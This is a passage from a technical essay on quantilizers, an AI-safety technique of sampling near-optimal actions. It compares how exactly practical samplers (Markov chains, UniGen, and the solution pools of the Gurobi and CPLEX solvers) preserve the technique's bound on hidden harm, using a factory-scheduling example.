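For some Markov chains, this takes surprisingly little extra computation. A Markov chain sampler starts from any solution and makes many small random changes, such as swapping two jobs, with probabilities chosen so that the distribution of its current solution approaches the target. Once the chain is reasonably close to the target, each further block of steps at least halves the total variation distance. If someone has proved that the blocks are short, the run time needed to reach a distance of δ grows only with log(1/δ). Getting from 1 to 0.01 takes about 7 halvings, and getting to 9 × 10^−14 takes about 44, so the sampler must run between six and seven times as long. A problem with n yes-or-no decisions has at most 2^n solutions, so the conversion never adds more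 than about n halvings.

All of this depends on the proof, because testing could not confirm a δ of 10^−13. That would take at least trillions of runs, and a chain stuck in one region of the solutions can look as though it has converged. The random seed also has to be long enough, however well the chain mixes.

The conversion is useless if the sampler has a fixed error. A heuristic with a time limit, a trained network or a faulty program may have an error of 1 per cent that extra running time doesn't remove. With 2^40 solutions, the formula then gives only an upper bound of about 10^10 on ρ. Repeating the run and picking one of the results at random doesn't help, because each result comes from the same distribution S.

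If a factory's worst possible damage, c_max, is known, the conversion is unnecessary. δ · c_max only has to be small compared with the bound already accepted. For example, with a bound of 100 and a worst damage of a million, a δ of 10^−5 adds 10 to the bound, whatever the size of the near-optimal set.

### The same problem in differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what the output of a computation can reveal about any one person in a dataset. Under the pure version, changing one person's record changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of e^ε. The approximate version allows an additional δ, so it is a hockey-stick guarantee with M = e^ε. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Purifying Approximate Differential Privacy with Randomized Post-processing*, warn that the δ could leave any event with a probability below δ completely unprotected. For example, a program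 that published the whole dataset once in a hundred runs, and otherwise revealed nothing, would satisfy the approximate definition with δ = 0.01.

Some private methods draw their answer at random from a distribution that favours accurate answers, and exact draws give pure privacy. Exact draws are usually too hard, so programmers approximate them with a Markov chain. *Privacy for Free* (2015) shows that if the approximate distribution is within δ of the exact one (adding up the differences over all outputs), the pure guarantee becomes an approximate one with an extra term of (1 + e^ε) · δ. *Tractable MCMC for Private Learning with Pure and Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2023) describes the result as a small probability of a catastrophic breach. A quantilizer with an approximate sampler has the same problem, except that the risk is hidden harm rather than a privacy breach.

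Mangoubi and Vishnoi (2021) set out to recover the pure guarantee in *Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions with Infinity-Distance Guarantees*. Infinity distance is the largest value of |log(S(x)/Q(x))|, so keeping it below ε keeps every probability within a factor e^ε of its target. They give a continuous counterpart of the faulty sampler. The target is uniform between 0 and 1, and the sampler puts probability δ on an interval so short that the density there is e^(1/δ). The total variation distance is at most 2δ, but the KL divergence is at least 1/2 however small δ is. At δ = 0.01, the sampler's density on that interval is about 10^43 times the target's.

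In a continuous space there is no N to put into the conversion, so Mangoubi and Vishnoi blur the samples. Their algorithm moves each sample to a random point in a small ball around it and stretches the result slightly outwards from the centre of the region. If the point is still inside the region, the algorithm returns it with probability 1/2, and otherwise it usually starts again with a fresh sample. Blurring spreads any spike over the volume of the ball. That volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the original sampler's δ has to be exponentially small too. This is practical, as before, because the run times of the best samplers for these problems grow only with a power of log(1/δ). Earlier methods with an infinity-distance guarantee walked on a fine grid, and their run time grew with 1/ε². *Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions over Polytopes via a Soft-Threshold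 Dikin Walk* (2022) later reduced the dependence on the number of dimensions further.

The result applies to convex regions with well-behaved densities, which covers one useful kind of quantilizer. If all the decisions are continuous quantities and the constraints and objective are linear, requiring a score above some threshold adds one more linear constraint. The near-optimal set is then a convex region with flat sides, and the algorithm can sample it uniformly to within a multiplicative error. Dividing a fixed amount of power among generators might fit this description. The factory's problem doesn't, because assigning a job to one machine or another is a discrete choice. For discrete problems, a program called UniGen provides a multiplicative guarantee using a different method.

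Lin and colleagues' method for finite sets of outputs numbers the outputs in binary, occasionally substitutes a random point, adds noise to the digits and rounds back. It requires δ < ε^d/(2d)^(3d), where d is the number of binary digits. With 2^40 outputs and ε = 1, δ must be below about 10^−228, far stricter than the 10^−13 that the factory needs. Part of the reason is that a private program's exact distribution may give some outputs little or no probability, whereas a quantilizer with a uniform base gives every near-optimal solution probability 1/N. Privacy also requires a limit on undersampling, which a quantilizer can ignore. At a δ of 10^−228, the factory's ρ would be indistinguishable from 1 even without added noise.

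### How cryptographers use the largest ratio

BLISS is a lattice-based digital signature scheme, which means its security rests on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. It uses random integers from a bell-shaped distribution, which the signing program generates from a table of probabilities rounded to a limited number of binary digits. The security proofs apply to the exact probabilities, so the designers need to know how many digits to store to ensure that an attacker who can't forge signatures under the exact distribution can't forge them under the rounded one either.

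A forgery is a rare harmful event, so the quantilizer's inequality applies here too. With total variation (which cryptographers call statistical distance), the distance has to be smaller than the attacker's chance of success, which may be tiny. With the Rényi divergence of infinite order, which is ρ, it is enough for rounding to multiply that chance by at most a constant such as 2. Bai and colleagues compare the precision each analysis requires for BLISS-IV, a version with 192-bit security. The analysis requires 192 binary digits with total variation, 97 with the KL divergence, and 57, 65 or 79 with ρ, depending on whether the attacker can collect 2^42, 2^50 or 2^64 signatures.

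The number of signatures matters because the ratios multiply over independent draws, such as when a factory makes a new schedule every day. If each draw has a ratio of at most 1 + 2^−p, where p is the number of digits, then the ratio for T draws is at most (1 + 2^−p)^T, which stays below 2 as long as p is slightly larger than log2 T.

Finite orders require still less precision, but the proofs become looser. At order 2, an attacker who succeeds with probability 0.001 under the rounded distribution might succeed only about once in a million attempts under the exact one, so the designers have to assume that the exact scheme is much more secure. Takashima and Takayasu (2015) reduce this loss by choosing the order to suit the attacker's probability of success instead of fixing it at 2.

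Bai and colleagues also explain where ratios are hard to use. Encryption is secure if an attacker can't tell two messages apart, and the attacker's success is measured as a difference between two probabilities. A limit on each ratio doesn't translate directly into a limit on that difference. Hidden benefits cause a similar difficulty for quantilizers because net harm is also a difference, so Carey's limit needs the extra term (R − 1) · b to allow for them.

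Cryptographers need fewer digits when they measure error with ρ, because rounding to p digits changes each stored probability by only a small percentage of its own value. A solver's search order doesn't limit the percentage change and can turn a probability of one in a trillion into one in a hundred, so ρ is the hardest measure to control for a solver.

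## Can near-optimal solutions be sampled with multiplicative error, and at what price?

One sampler keeps ρ at exactly 1 without any theory of search. It draws actions from the base distribution until one falls in the best fraction q, then returns it. Each draw succeeds with probability q, so this takes 1/q draws on average. With q = 0.001, the factory would need about 1,000 random schedules on average, or about 4,600 for a 99 per cent chance of finding a good one. The factory would also need to know the cutoff finishing time for the best thousandth, which it could estimate by taking the 100th best time from a trial batch of 100,000 random schedules.

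Taylor set out the cost constraint in a forum post that LessWrong dates to September 2015, and the comments under it discuss this method. One commenter objected that no tractable algorithm seemed to exist for the general case. The reply was that if q isn't too low, one can take many samples and score them, though scoring might take a lot of resources. The commenter answered that he meant the case where 1/q draws are too slow and the AI has to perform a real search. He had also suggested protecting only against cost functions that a program can learn, which would make training possible but give up the guarantee for all other harms.

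Each further bit of selection doubles the number of draws the method needs. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that quantilizing a generative model this way probably can't compete with a bigger model trained for longer.

More basically, the factory can't easily draw a random feasible schedule, because assigning jobs to machines at random almost always breaks some constraint. Each draw from the base therefore requires solving a constraint problem, and the factory might as well include the finishing time among the constraints.

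### Turning the cut-off into a constraint

Suppose the factory adds the constraint "finish by time t" to its formal model, so that the solutions are exactly the schedules that meet the cut-off. If the factory can choose t so that these schedules make up a fraction q of all feasible ones, and can draw from them evenly, it has a quantilizer that never rejects a schedule for being too slow.

To choose t, a program estimates how many feasible schedules there are and how many of them finish by t, then adjusts t until the fraction that finish by t is about q. If finishing times are whole minutes within a week, 14 rounds are enough, because each round halves the range of possible values of t.

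Let A be the number of feasible schedules and N the number that finish by t. A sampler with multiplicative error ε gives each of the N schedules a probability of at most (1+ε)/N, while the uniform base gives it 1/A. If the estimated fraction is q and the true fraction is at least q/(1+ε'), then:

S(x)/γ(x) ≤ (1+ε) · A/N ≤ (1+ε)(1+ε')/q

The counting error multiplies the sampling error. Both A and N are estimates, so if each is right to within a factor of 1.8, the fraction may be wrong by a factor of 1.8², or 3.24. The factory's bound would then rise from 100 to 324 even with perfectly uniform sampling.

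Delannoy and Meel (2022), in *On Almost-Uniform Generation of SAT Solutions*, reduce this error with a standard trick. They combine k copies of the formula, each with its own variables, into one. If the original has N solutions, the combined formula has N^k. Counting those to within a factor of 2 and taking the k-th root gives N to within a factor of 2^(1/k). With eight copies the factor is about 1.09, which makes 1+ε' about 1.19, but the solver has to handle a formula eight times as long.

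The factory could also remove the factor 1+ε' from its bound by choosing t so that the estimated fraction is (1+ε')q. The true fraction is then at least q, but some of the extra schedules this admits finish later.

Approximate counters also fail outright with some small probability δ. In the worst case, a failed count leads to a cut-off so strict that only one schedule meets it, which adds as much as δ to that schedule's probability. To keep this from raising the bound by more than a tenth, δ must be at most 0.1/N, as in the conversion from total variation. A δ this small is practical because the usual way to reduce it, repeating the count and taking the median, takes work that grows only with log(1/δ).

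Ties can leave no cut-off that gives exactly 1,000 schedules. Suppose 900 finish within 480 minutes and 5,000 finish within 481. The factory can sample from the 900 with probability 0.878 and from the 5,000 otherwise. Each of the 900 then has probability 1/1,000, and the 4,100 tied schedules share the remaining tenth of the probability equally. This is the quantilizer that divides the leftover probability among tied actions.

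### Parity constraints and small cells

Drawing evenly from the N schedules is harder. UniGen does this for problems written as Boolean formulas, whose variables are all true or false. *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2014) presents it as a tool for testing computer chips. Engineers feed a simulated chip random inputs that satisfy certain constraints. They don't know where the bugs are, so they want every valid input to be about equally likely.

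UniGen relies on a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy a formula or proves that there are none. The solver can list all solutions of a formula if there are only a few dozen, by excluding each one it finds and searching again. UniGen therefore divides the solutions into small random groups, called cells, and lists the solutions in only one cell.

It makes the cuts with parity constraints. Each constraint includes each variable with probability 1/2 and requires the number of true values among the included variables to be even or odd, decided by a coin toss. Any given solution satisfies a constraint with probability 1/2, so it survives i constraints with probability 2^−i. Any three solutions also survive independently of one another, which is enough to show that cell sizes rarely stray far from their average.

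A run goes as follows:

1. UniGen computes a target cell size from the tolerance ε. If the whole formula has too few solutions to need cutting, it lists them all and returns one at random.
2. Otherwise it estimates the number of solutions to within a factor of 1.8, with 80 per cent confidence, and works out roughly how many parity constraints would leave a cell of the target size.
3. It tries up to four consecutive numbers of constraints, starting with the lowest and making fresh random choices each time. For each it asks the solver to list the cell, stopping if the cell turns out to be too big.
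4. It returns a random member of the first cell whose size is within the allowed range. If none of the cells is, the run fails.

The allowed range depends on a number κ between 0 and 1, which UniGen finds by solving

ε = (1+κ) · (2.23 + 0.48/(1−κ)²) − 1

The target cell size is 3√e · (1 + 1/κ)², rounded up, and a cell may be larger or smaller by a factor of about 1+κ. Chakraborty and colleagues used ε = 6 in their experiments, which gives κ ≈ 0.54 and a target of 40 solutions, so UniGen accepts cells with 26 to 62. For a near-optimal set of 2^40 schedules, UniGen would need about 35 parity constraints. Drawing these over 72 variables takes more than 2,500 random bits, so a 32-bit seed would be far too short.

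By the theorem, for any ε above 1.71, each of the N solutions has a probability between 1/((1+ε)(N−1)) and (1+ε)/(N−1). With ε = 6, ρ is at most about 7, and the factory's bound rises from 100 to 700. This factor doesn't depend on the size of the near-optimal set. To keep the bound at 100, the factory could raise q from 0.001 to 0.007 and choose among the best 7,000 schedules. The base's expected damage is 0.1, so the bound would be 7 × 0.1/0.007 = 100.

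The limit of 1.71 comes from the formula for κ, which gives κ = 0 and an infinite target cell size at ε = 1.71. Tolerances just above 1.71 are also impractical, because ε = 2 would require cells of about 1,000 solutions.

The 7 isn't quite exact, because the proof assumes that the ideal number of parity constraints is a whole number. Chakraborty and colleagues note that a more careful analysis would scale the probabilities by constant factors. In practice the sampling was much more even than the theorem requires. They drew four million samples from a formula with 16,384 solutions, and the counts were almost indistinguishable from those of a perfectly uniform sampler.

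Some earlier programs have a "near-uniform" guarantee, which is useless for a quantilizer despite the similar name. Under this guarantee, every solution has a probability of at least c/N for some constant c below 1. A tester needs this lower limit to be sure of reaching every bug, but it leaves a probability of 1−c that could all go to one schedule. Two common ways to speed up these programs, shortening the parity constraints and reusing the number of constraints from one run in the next, also remove their guarantees.

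### What failed runs cost

UniGen's theorem gives the probability that a single run returns x. A run may return nothing, but the theorem guarantees a chance of success of at least 0.62. If the factory repeats failed runs until one succeeds, the probability of each solution is its single-run probability divided by the chance of success. In the worst case, this raises ρ from 7 to 7/0.62, or about 11.3, and the bound from 700 to about 1,130.

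The factory can avoid most of this increase. In the main comparison by Chakraborty and colleagues, the success rate was 0.98 or higher on all 12 problems, and at 0.98 the bound is about 714. Unlike ρ, the success rate is easy to measure, because it is the probability of a single common event, so a few hundred runs give a good estimate. The factory could also stop after a failed run and use a schedule it already knows is safe. The bound of 700 then needs no correction, although the factory loses some performance on those days.

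Time limits have a similar effect. Chakraborty and colleagues gave the solver 2,500 seconds for each request and drew new parity constraints after a timeout. The theorem doesn't cover these retries, which shift probability away from schedules in cells that are slow to list. But if the solver times out on at most a tenth of its attempts, no schedule's probability rises by more than about 11 per cent (a factor of 1/0.9). The factory can find the share of timeouts in its logs.

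### How much harder is sampling than solving?

Counting the solutions of a Boolean formula exactly is probably much harder than finding one. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (Meel, 2017) cites Toda's theorem that a single call to an exact counter would be enough to solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a family that extends well beyond what a SAT solver handles directly. Approximate counting is much easier. Stockmeyer showed that it takes only a polynomial number of calls to an ideal SAT solver, one that solves every formula in a single step.

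Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani showed that approximate counting and almost-uniform sampling are equally hard, up to a polynomial factor. Their sampler fixes one variable at a time. For the factory, it would estimate the fraction of near-optimal schedules that put job 1 on machine A, assign the job to A with that probability, then repeat this for the next decision. The errors multiply over all n variables, so each count must be accurate to within about one part in n.

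Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank removed the error. They also cut the solutions into cells, but they number the places in a cell up to a fixed maximum and pick a place at random. If the place is empty, the run fails. A solution in a small cell is therefore no more likely to be picked than one in a large cell. But the method only works if every cell is within the size limit, which requires much more complicated random cuts than parity constraints. Soos, Gocht and Meel (2020), in *Tinted, Detached, and Lazy CNF-XOR solving*, report that in practice the method didn't get beyond a few tens of variables.

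Delannoy and Meel removed UniGen's limit on ε while keeping the parity constraints. Their program calls an approximate counter once and examines one random cell with an expected size of 200 solutions, or 2/ε if that is larger. They define the guarantee for runs that return a solution, so it needs no correction for failures. They compare the number of solver calls, ignoring constant factors:

| Method | Tolerance | Solver calls for n variables |
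|---|---|---|
| Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank | Exact | n² log n |
| Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani | Any ε > 0 | n² log n + n log n · log(1/ε) |
| UniGen | ε > 1.71 | 1/(ε−1.71)² + log n |
| Delannoy and Meel | Any ε > 0 | 1/ε + log n · log(1/ε) |

With ε = 0.1, the factory's bound is 110, or about 131 with the counting error from eight copies. So in theory, quantilizing isn't much harder than optimizing. An optimizer can repeatedly use a solver to check whether any schedule finishes by time t, and the quantilizer replaces each check with an approximate count of the schedules that do. The 2015 comment that no tractable algorithm seemed to exist still holds in the sense that the problem is NP-hard, but finding the best schedule is also NP-hard.

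### The sizes reached so far

Real solvers don't answer in a single step, and parity constraints are particularly hard for them. According to Soos and colleagues, samplers of this kind spend over 99 per cent of their run time in the SAT solver. Their version, UniGen3, is faster mainly because its solver handles parity constraints better. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, it solved 1,063 of 1,896 benchmark problems, and the previous version solved 1,012. Delannoy and Meel's program sampled from all 562 of their benchmarks within an hour each. The method of Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani timed out on 544 of those benchmarks, and the method of Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank timed out on all of them.

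The number of variables is a misleading measure of size. The largest formula that Chakraborty and colleagues sampled had 486,193 variables and took about 13 minutes per sample. But 31 of those variables determined all the others, so the formula had at most 2^31 solutions, or about two billion. The parity constraints only needed to involve those 31, so each contained about 16 variables instead of over 240,000. None of the 12 problems in the main comparison had a determining set larger than 72. Since 72 yes-or-no variables can represent every possible order of at most 22 jobs, a real factory's schedule would probably need far more. The method's speed still fell short of what chip makers needed, so Chakraborty, Fremont and colleagues made it easier to run on many processors at once (*On Parallel Scalable Uniform SAT Witness Generation*, 2015).

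A tight cut-off probably makes sampling even slower. The solver has to prove that it has found every solution in a cell. Optimizers do something similar when they prove that no better schedule exists, and this is often the slowest part of their work. They can skip the proof and settle for a schedule that is good enough, but a sampler that skips it can't establish the cell's size. Chakraborty and colleagues used problems from circuits, program synthesis and similar sources, so their run times are little guide to sampling schedules close to the optimum.

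If q isn't too small, the factory can leave the cut-off out of the formula, sample almost uniformly from all feasible schedules, and reject those that finish too late. This takes about 1/q samples per accepted schedule, or about half an hour if q = 0.001 and each sample takes two seconds. The density ratio is at most (1+ε)²/q. The factor 1+ε is squared because the sampler may both favour a particular good schedule and return good schedules too rarely overall. For q = 0.01, the bound is 121 with ε = 0.1 and 4,900 with ε = 6.

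Other researchers look for samplers that need no SAT solver and are provably fast on random formulas. *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random $k$-SAT Solutions* (2026) reviews their progress on formulas in which each constraint involves k variables. Their measure of progress is density, the number of constraints per variable. Chen, Galanis and colleagues reached densities up to 2^(0.039k) in nearly linear time, and He, Wu and Yang reached 2^(k/3) divided by a polynomial in k. For k = 30, these densities are about 2 and at most 1,000, whereas random formulas have solutions up to a density of about 740 million. One question in the 2026 paper is whether polynomial-time sampling is possible at densities of 2^k divided by a polynomial in k, which is much closer to that limit.

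Even a positive answer might not help a quantilizer. The paper's question is about a sampler with a run time polynomial in 1/ε. If ε is a total variation distance, as is usual in this field, the factory would have to set it to about 0.1/N to control ρ. The run time could then grow as a power of N, rather than with log N as it does for a fast Markov chain.

### Other kinds of variables and other bases

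Schedulers often use constraint programming, in which a variable can take many values, such as the hour a job starts. Pesant, Quimper and Verhaeghe sample from constraint programming models directly. They replace parity constraints with random linear equations in modular arithmetic, which have the same probabilistic guarantees, and their samples were almost uniform in tests. An earlier method by Vavrille and colleagues, which used random tables of allowed values, had no guarantee, and its samples generally weren't uniform in practice.

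Continuous quantities, such as the power sent to a machine, have to be rounded before any of these programs can handle them. Rounding each quantity to 20 binary digits adds 20 variables to the determining set. Rounding also changes the base distribution to a uniform one over the grid of rounded values, so the assumption of low average harm has to hold over that grid.

Sampling is harder when the base distribution is not uniform. Meel describes a program, WeightGen, that samples solutions in proportion to given weights. It needs an upper limit on the ratio between the largest and smallest weights, and it takes more computation as that ratio grows. If human schedulers use one schedule every 20 days and another once in ten million days, the ratio is 500,000. Meel and his co-authors also turned weighted counting problems into unweighted ones. One way is to add variables so that each solution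 appears in a number of copies proportional to its weight. The same idea works for sampling, and a ratio of 500,000 takes only about 19 extra variables.

Both approaches require a formula that the solver can use for the base probabilities. A neural network trained to imitate human schedulers doesn't provide one in any practical form. The factory can still draw schedules from the network and reject the slow ones, but this takes about 1/q draws for each schedule it uses.

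## What density ratio does a solver's pool or ranked list have?

A factory that finds almost-uniform sampling too slow probably already has a solver that returns several good schedules from one run. Picking one of those at random takes almost no extra work, but it only resembles quantilizing. The list usually leaves out most of the near-optimal schedules, so the few on it share all of the probability.

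### How a solver ends up with several solutions

Gurobi and IBM's CPLEX, two commercial solvers, work by branch and bound. The factory describes its schedules with variables that must be whole numbers, such as one that is 1 if job 4 runs on machine A and 0 if it doesn't. The solver first solves a relaxed version of the problem, which is much easier because it drops the whole-number requirement. If the solution gives that variable the value 0.5, the solver splits the problem into one subproblem where it is 0 and another where it is 1, then treats each the same way. The best complete schedule found so far is called the incumbent. The solver discards a subproblem whenever its relaxed version has no solution better than the incumbent.

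Discarding subproblems avoids most of the computation, but it also discards near-optimal schedules. If the best schedule in a subproblem finishes a minute after the incumbent, the subproblem can't contain the optimum, so the solver never searches it. The blog post *Solution Pool* (2013) describes how the solver can also miss schedules that are just as good as the one it finds. When the relaxed answer consists of whole numbers, the usual splitting rule has nothing to split on, even though the subproblem may contain other equally good schedules.

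An ordinary run therefore yields only the schedules the solver happened to find. Some are former incumbents, each worse than the one that replaced it. Others come from heuristics, which quickly build a complete schedule without working through all the subproblems. To return more schedules, the solver has to keep searching after it has found the optimum.

The one-tree algorithm, which Danna and colleagues introduced in 2007, collects near-optimal schedules by storing subproblems that an ordinary search would throw away. According to van der Leeden's *Comparing Algorithms for Generating Multiple Solutions for Mixed Integer Programming Problems* (2022), it first finds the optimum in the usual way, then reopens the stored subproblems and collects schedules within a chosen percentage of the optimum. In this second phase it splits on any variable that still has more than one possible value, so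 a whole-number answer no longer ends the search. It stops once it has the requested number of schedules. If the user asks for ten and a thousand qualify, which ten come back depends on the order in which the program opens subproblems. CPLEX uses this algorithm in populate, its function for filling a solution pool.

### What the settings promise

By default, Gurobi looks for one optimal solution, and Gurobi's *PoolSearchMode* calls the others it keeps "incidental". According to Gurobi's *Solution Pool*, solving the same model again with different settings can produce different suboptimal solutions, or none. Gurobi's two other modes search further. IBM's *solution pool intensity* describes CPLEX's scale of effort, which runs from 1 to 4.

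| Setting | What the user gets | Is the list complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, mode 0 (default) | One optimal solution and whatever else turned up | No |
| Gurobi, mode 1 | Extra solutions of no guaranteed quality | No |
| Gurobi, mode 2 | The n best solutions, or all of them if there are fewer than n | Yes, if the search finishes with the optimality tolerance at zero |
| CPLEX, intensity 1 to 3 | Increasing numbers of solutions | Not necessarily |
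| CPLEX, intensity 4 | Every solution, up to a limit on their number | Yes, with some exceptions |

In mode 1, Gurobi may also simplify the model beforehand in ways that remove feasible solutions, as long as one optimal solution survives.

None of these settings guarantees how likely a given solution is to enter the pool. AIMMS's *Solution Pool*, the documentation for a modelling program that can run CPLEX, recommends pools when some constraints are hard to write down, so that a person can choose the solution that best fits criteria missing from the model. This would help with the cooling circuit if the planner knew about it, but a quantilizer is meant for harms that nobody has thought of. If the planner ranks the schedules by finishing time and always takes the top one, the density ratio is the same as a maximizer's.

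A user posted *What is the most efficient way to generate a random solution* on Gurobi's support forum. The reply was that generating one requires listing all the solutions first.

### A fixed pool

Suppose the solver always produces the same pool of m schedules, all of them near-optimal. Their probabilities add up to 1, so at least one has a probability of 1/m or more. The exact quantilizer gives that schedule 1/N under a uniform base, so

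ρ ≥ (1/m) / (1/N) = N/m

A uniform pick from the pool has exactly this ρ, and any uneven pick has a higher one. If some members of the pool aren't near-optimal, the same argument gives a density ratio R of at least A/m, where A is the number of feasible schedules. If the base isn't uniform, R is at least 1 divided by the pool's total base probability. The factory can reach this minimum by picking schedules from the pool in proportion to their base probabilities.

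CPLEX's populate function stops at 20 solutions by default, according to IBM's *maximum number of solutions generated for solution pool by populate*. If the factory keeps a pool of 20 near-optimal schedules and picks one at random each morning, ρ is 1,000/20 = 50, the density ratio is 50,000, and the bound on expected damage is 50,000 × 0.1 = 5,000.

Now suppose 8 of the 20 schedules run both machines at full load. The expected damage is 8/20 × 1,000 = 400, compared with 10 for the exact quantilizer. The bound still holds but is useless, because no schedule can do more than 1,000 units of damage.

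If someone had picked the 20 schedules at random from the 1,000 near-optimal ones, the chance of getting at least 8 of the 10 harmful ones would be about two in ten trillion. That probability doesn't apply to a fixed pool, because the solver's search determines which schedules go into it and may favour whatever makes those schedules harmful.

The pool would need more than 100 schedules for the bound to fall below 1,000, because 100 of the million feasible schedules are harmful and the bound does not rule out a pool made up entirely of those 100.

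Changing the random seed helps only if it changes the pool. With s seeds, the solver can produce at most s pools, which contain at most s · m different schedules between them, so

ρ ≥ N/(sm)

With pools of 20, the factory needs at least 50 seeds to reach ρ = 1, and with exactly 50, each near-optimal schedule must appear in exactly one pool. With 2^40 near-optimal schedules, it would need about 55 billion seeds, more than a 32-bit seed can provide.

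The true ρ can be far above this lower limit. In *Finding Multiple Optimal Solutions to an Integer Linear Program by Random Perturbations*, Schulhof, Sukprasert and colleagues (2025) ran Gurobi 500 times with different seeds on a problem with 315 optimal solutions, and it returned the same one every time. With one solution per run, the formula would allow ρ = 1, but their result suggests a ρ of about 315.

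A small pool does no harm if its contents are random enough, like the cells from which UniGen picks.

### The K best schedules

If a solver finds the K best of A feasible schedules and the factory picks one of those K uniformly at random, the result is an exact quantilizer with q = K/A. For the best 20 of a million schedules, q is 0.00002. The density ratio is 50,000 and the bound is 5,000, both the same as for the fixed pool.

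Under a uniform base, the bound for a uniform pick depends only on how many different schedules are on the list. The ranking affects only performance, so a factory that picks from 20 incidental schedules has the same worst-case bound as one that picks from the best 20, but will usually get slower schedules.

Mistakes in the ranking therefore don't weaken the bound. Gurobi gives the example of a search for the ten best solutions that runs out of time. The solver has proved that every solution it hasn't found scores 200 or worse, where lower is better, and four of the ten on its list score below 200. Those four are certainly the best four. Picking only from them would make the procedure an exact quantilizer but would raise R from A/10 to A/4. Picking from all ten is safer, although some may not belong to the best ten.

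For the same reason, the cap of A/K holds when schedules tie, whichever of them the solver picks. If 3,000 schedules finish at the same minute and the list has room for only 20 of them, the solver's search order determines which 20 it includes.

For q = 0.001, the factory needs the best 1,000 schedules. The sequential method finds the optimum, adds a constraint that rules it out, and solves again. Van der Leeden's constraint requires at least one yes-or-no variable to differ from the previous solution. In a problem with only such variables, each round returns the next best schedule, provided the solver proves it optimal. In her test, which asked for ten solutions within 1 per cent of the optimum, the sequential method was on average 500 times faster than her version of the one-tree algorithm. But her version was also about 2,000 times slower than the original, so the difference in speed probably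 comes more from the programming than from the methods.

The factory needs at least an approximate count of its feasible schedules, A, to know its q and therefore its bound. A search for the K best doesn't provide that count. Picking from the best 20 gives a density ratio of 50,000 if there are a million feasible schedules, and 5 × 10^13 if there are 10^15.

### Why diversity is not uniformity

A pool full of near-copies gives a planner little to choose from, so some methods select for variety. CPLEX normally replaces the oldest solution with the newest when its pool is full, but IBM's *solution pool replacement strategy* also offers a setting that builds a diverse set. *Computing diverse solutions to optimization problems* describes choosing near-optimal solutions to maximize the total Hamming distance between pairs. The Hamming distance is the number of yes-or-no variables on which two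 solutions differ.

A diverse pool of 20 schedules still has a ρ of 50, because N/m doesn't depend on which schedules are in the pool. Diversity can also make the pool less representative. If a fraction p of the pool has the value 1 for some variable, two random picks from the pool differ on it with probability 2p(1−p), which is largest when p is 1/2. Van der Leeden therefore looks for an average distance per variable as close as possible to 0.5, the maximum. Maximizing distance favours a pool that is evenly split on every variable, even one that has the same value in 99 per cent of near-optimal schedules.

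Suppose running both machines at once means rearranging most of the jobs. The 10 near-optimal schedules that run both might differ from the other 990 in a hundred variables, while schedules within each group differ in only a few. A pool of 20 contains the largest number of distant pairs when it takes 10 schedules from each group. The pool then includes all 10 harmful schedules, and the expected damage is 500. Starting the selection from a different random schedule each time wouldn't help, because the pool would still include those 10.

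Random changes to the objective can overweight isolated solutions too. The reply on Gurobi's forum suggested this method for getting varied solutions but warned that it doesn't guarantee how random they are. Schulhof and colleagues use it in a program called MORSE, which multiplies each coefficient in the objective by a random number very close to 1. If all the variables and original coefficients are whole numbers, the changes are too small to make a suboptimal solution beat an optimal one, so they only break ties between optimal solutions.

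One of their applications is to find the smallest set of genes that a cancer treatment could target. MORSE doesn't always return every optimal set with equal probability in problems of this kind, although Schulhof and colleagues claim to prove that it does. Suppose the smallest sets are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {4, 5}. MORSE gives each gene a random weight and returns the pair with the lowest total. It has a 38 per cent chance (23/60) of returning {4, 5} and about a 31 per cent chance of returning each of the other pairs. If gene 1 has a high weight, both of its pairs tend to have high totals, and if it has a low weight, both tend to have low totals, but only one can be returned. The proof renumbers the genes to turn one optimal set into another, but the same renumbering may turn the remaining optimal sets into sets that aren't optimal.

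Here ρ is only 1.15. But suppose there are 1,000 optimal pairs, of which 999 contain gene 1 and the last shares no gene with them. The last pair then wins about one time in six, so ρ is about 167.

### Listing every near-optimal schedule

If the list contains every near-optimal schedule exactly once, a uniform pick gives each a probability of 1/N, so ρ is 1 and the solver's search order no longer matters. Listing every schedule may well be practical when there are 1,000. In Gurobi's mode 2, the factory could ask for up to 2,000 schedules within the cut-off. If the search finishes and returns only 1,000, there are no others. In CPLEX, the factory would choose intensity 4 and raise the limit on the number of solutions from its default of 20. IBM suggests a limit of 2.1 billion for listing all optimal solutions.

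Software faults can also cut the list short. *Solution Pool* tested CPLEX on a toy problem in which one particular yes-or-no variable must be 1 and so must at least a third of all the variables. With 12 variables, the problem has 1,981 optimal solutions. At the highest intensity and with a limit of 100 solutions, CPLEX returned only one for each small size tested. IBM's support team confirmed a bug. CPLEX stopped because a simple heuristic had found an optimal solution before the program had built the tree of subproblems that its populate procedure needs. If CPLEX always returns the same one of the 1,981 solutions, ρ is 1,981.

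Schulhof and colleagues found a similar failure on a benchmark problem with 51 optimal solutions. CPLEX returned only one of them, even after they raised the limit to 26,112. The settings may explain this, since CPLEX tries to list every solution only at intensity 4. They knew 50 were missing because they had counted the solutions with another solver, SCIP. The factory could check its own list the same way.

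The list must also include each schedule only once. When Schulhof and colleagues took 50 to 100 optimal solutions from Gurobi's pool, many were copies of the same gene set that differed only in variables outside the objective. If the factory's model can represent one near-optimal schedule in 50 ways and each of the other 999 in only one, the list has 1,049 entries. A uniform pick returns the first schedule 4.8 per cent of the time instead of 0.1 per cent, so ρ is about 48. Removing the copies before picking reduces ρ to 1.

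If start times can take any value, there are infinitely many schedules. To keep them from filling the pool, Gurobi treats solutions as equivalent if their whole-number variables agree, so each combination of whole-number choices appears with just one set of start times. The bound then covers only harm that depends on those choices.

The main obstacle to listing every solution is the number of solutions. SCIP listed 86,186 optimal solutions of one benchmark problem within a 24-hour time limit. Listing 2^40 schedules would take about 35 years even at 1,000 a second, whereas UniGen needs to list only a few dozen for each draw.

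## How uneven are practical samplers, and can it be checked?

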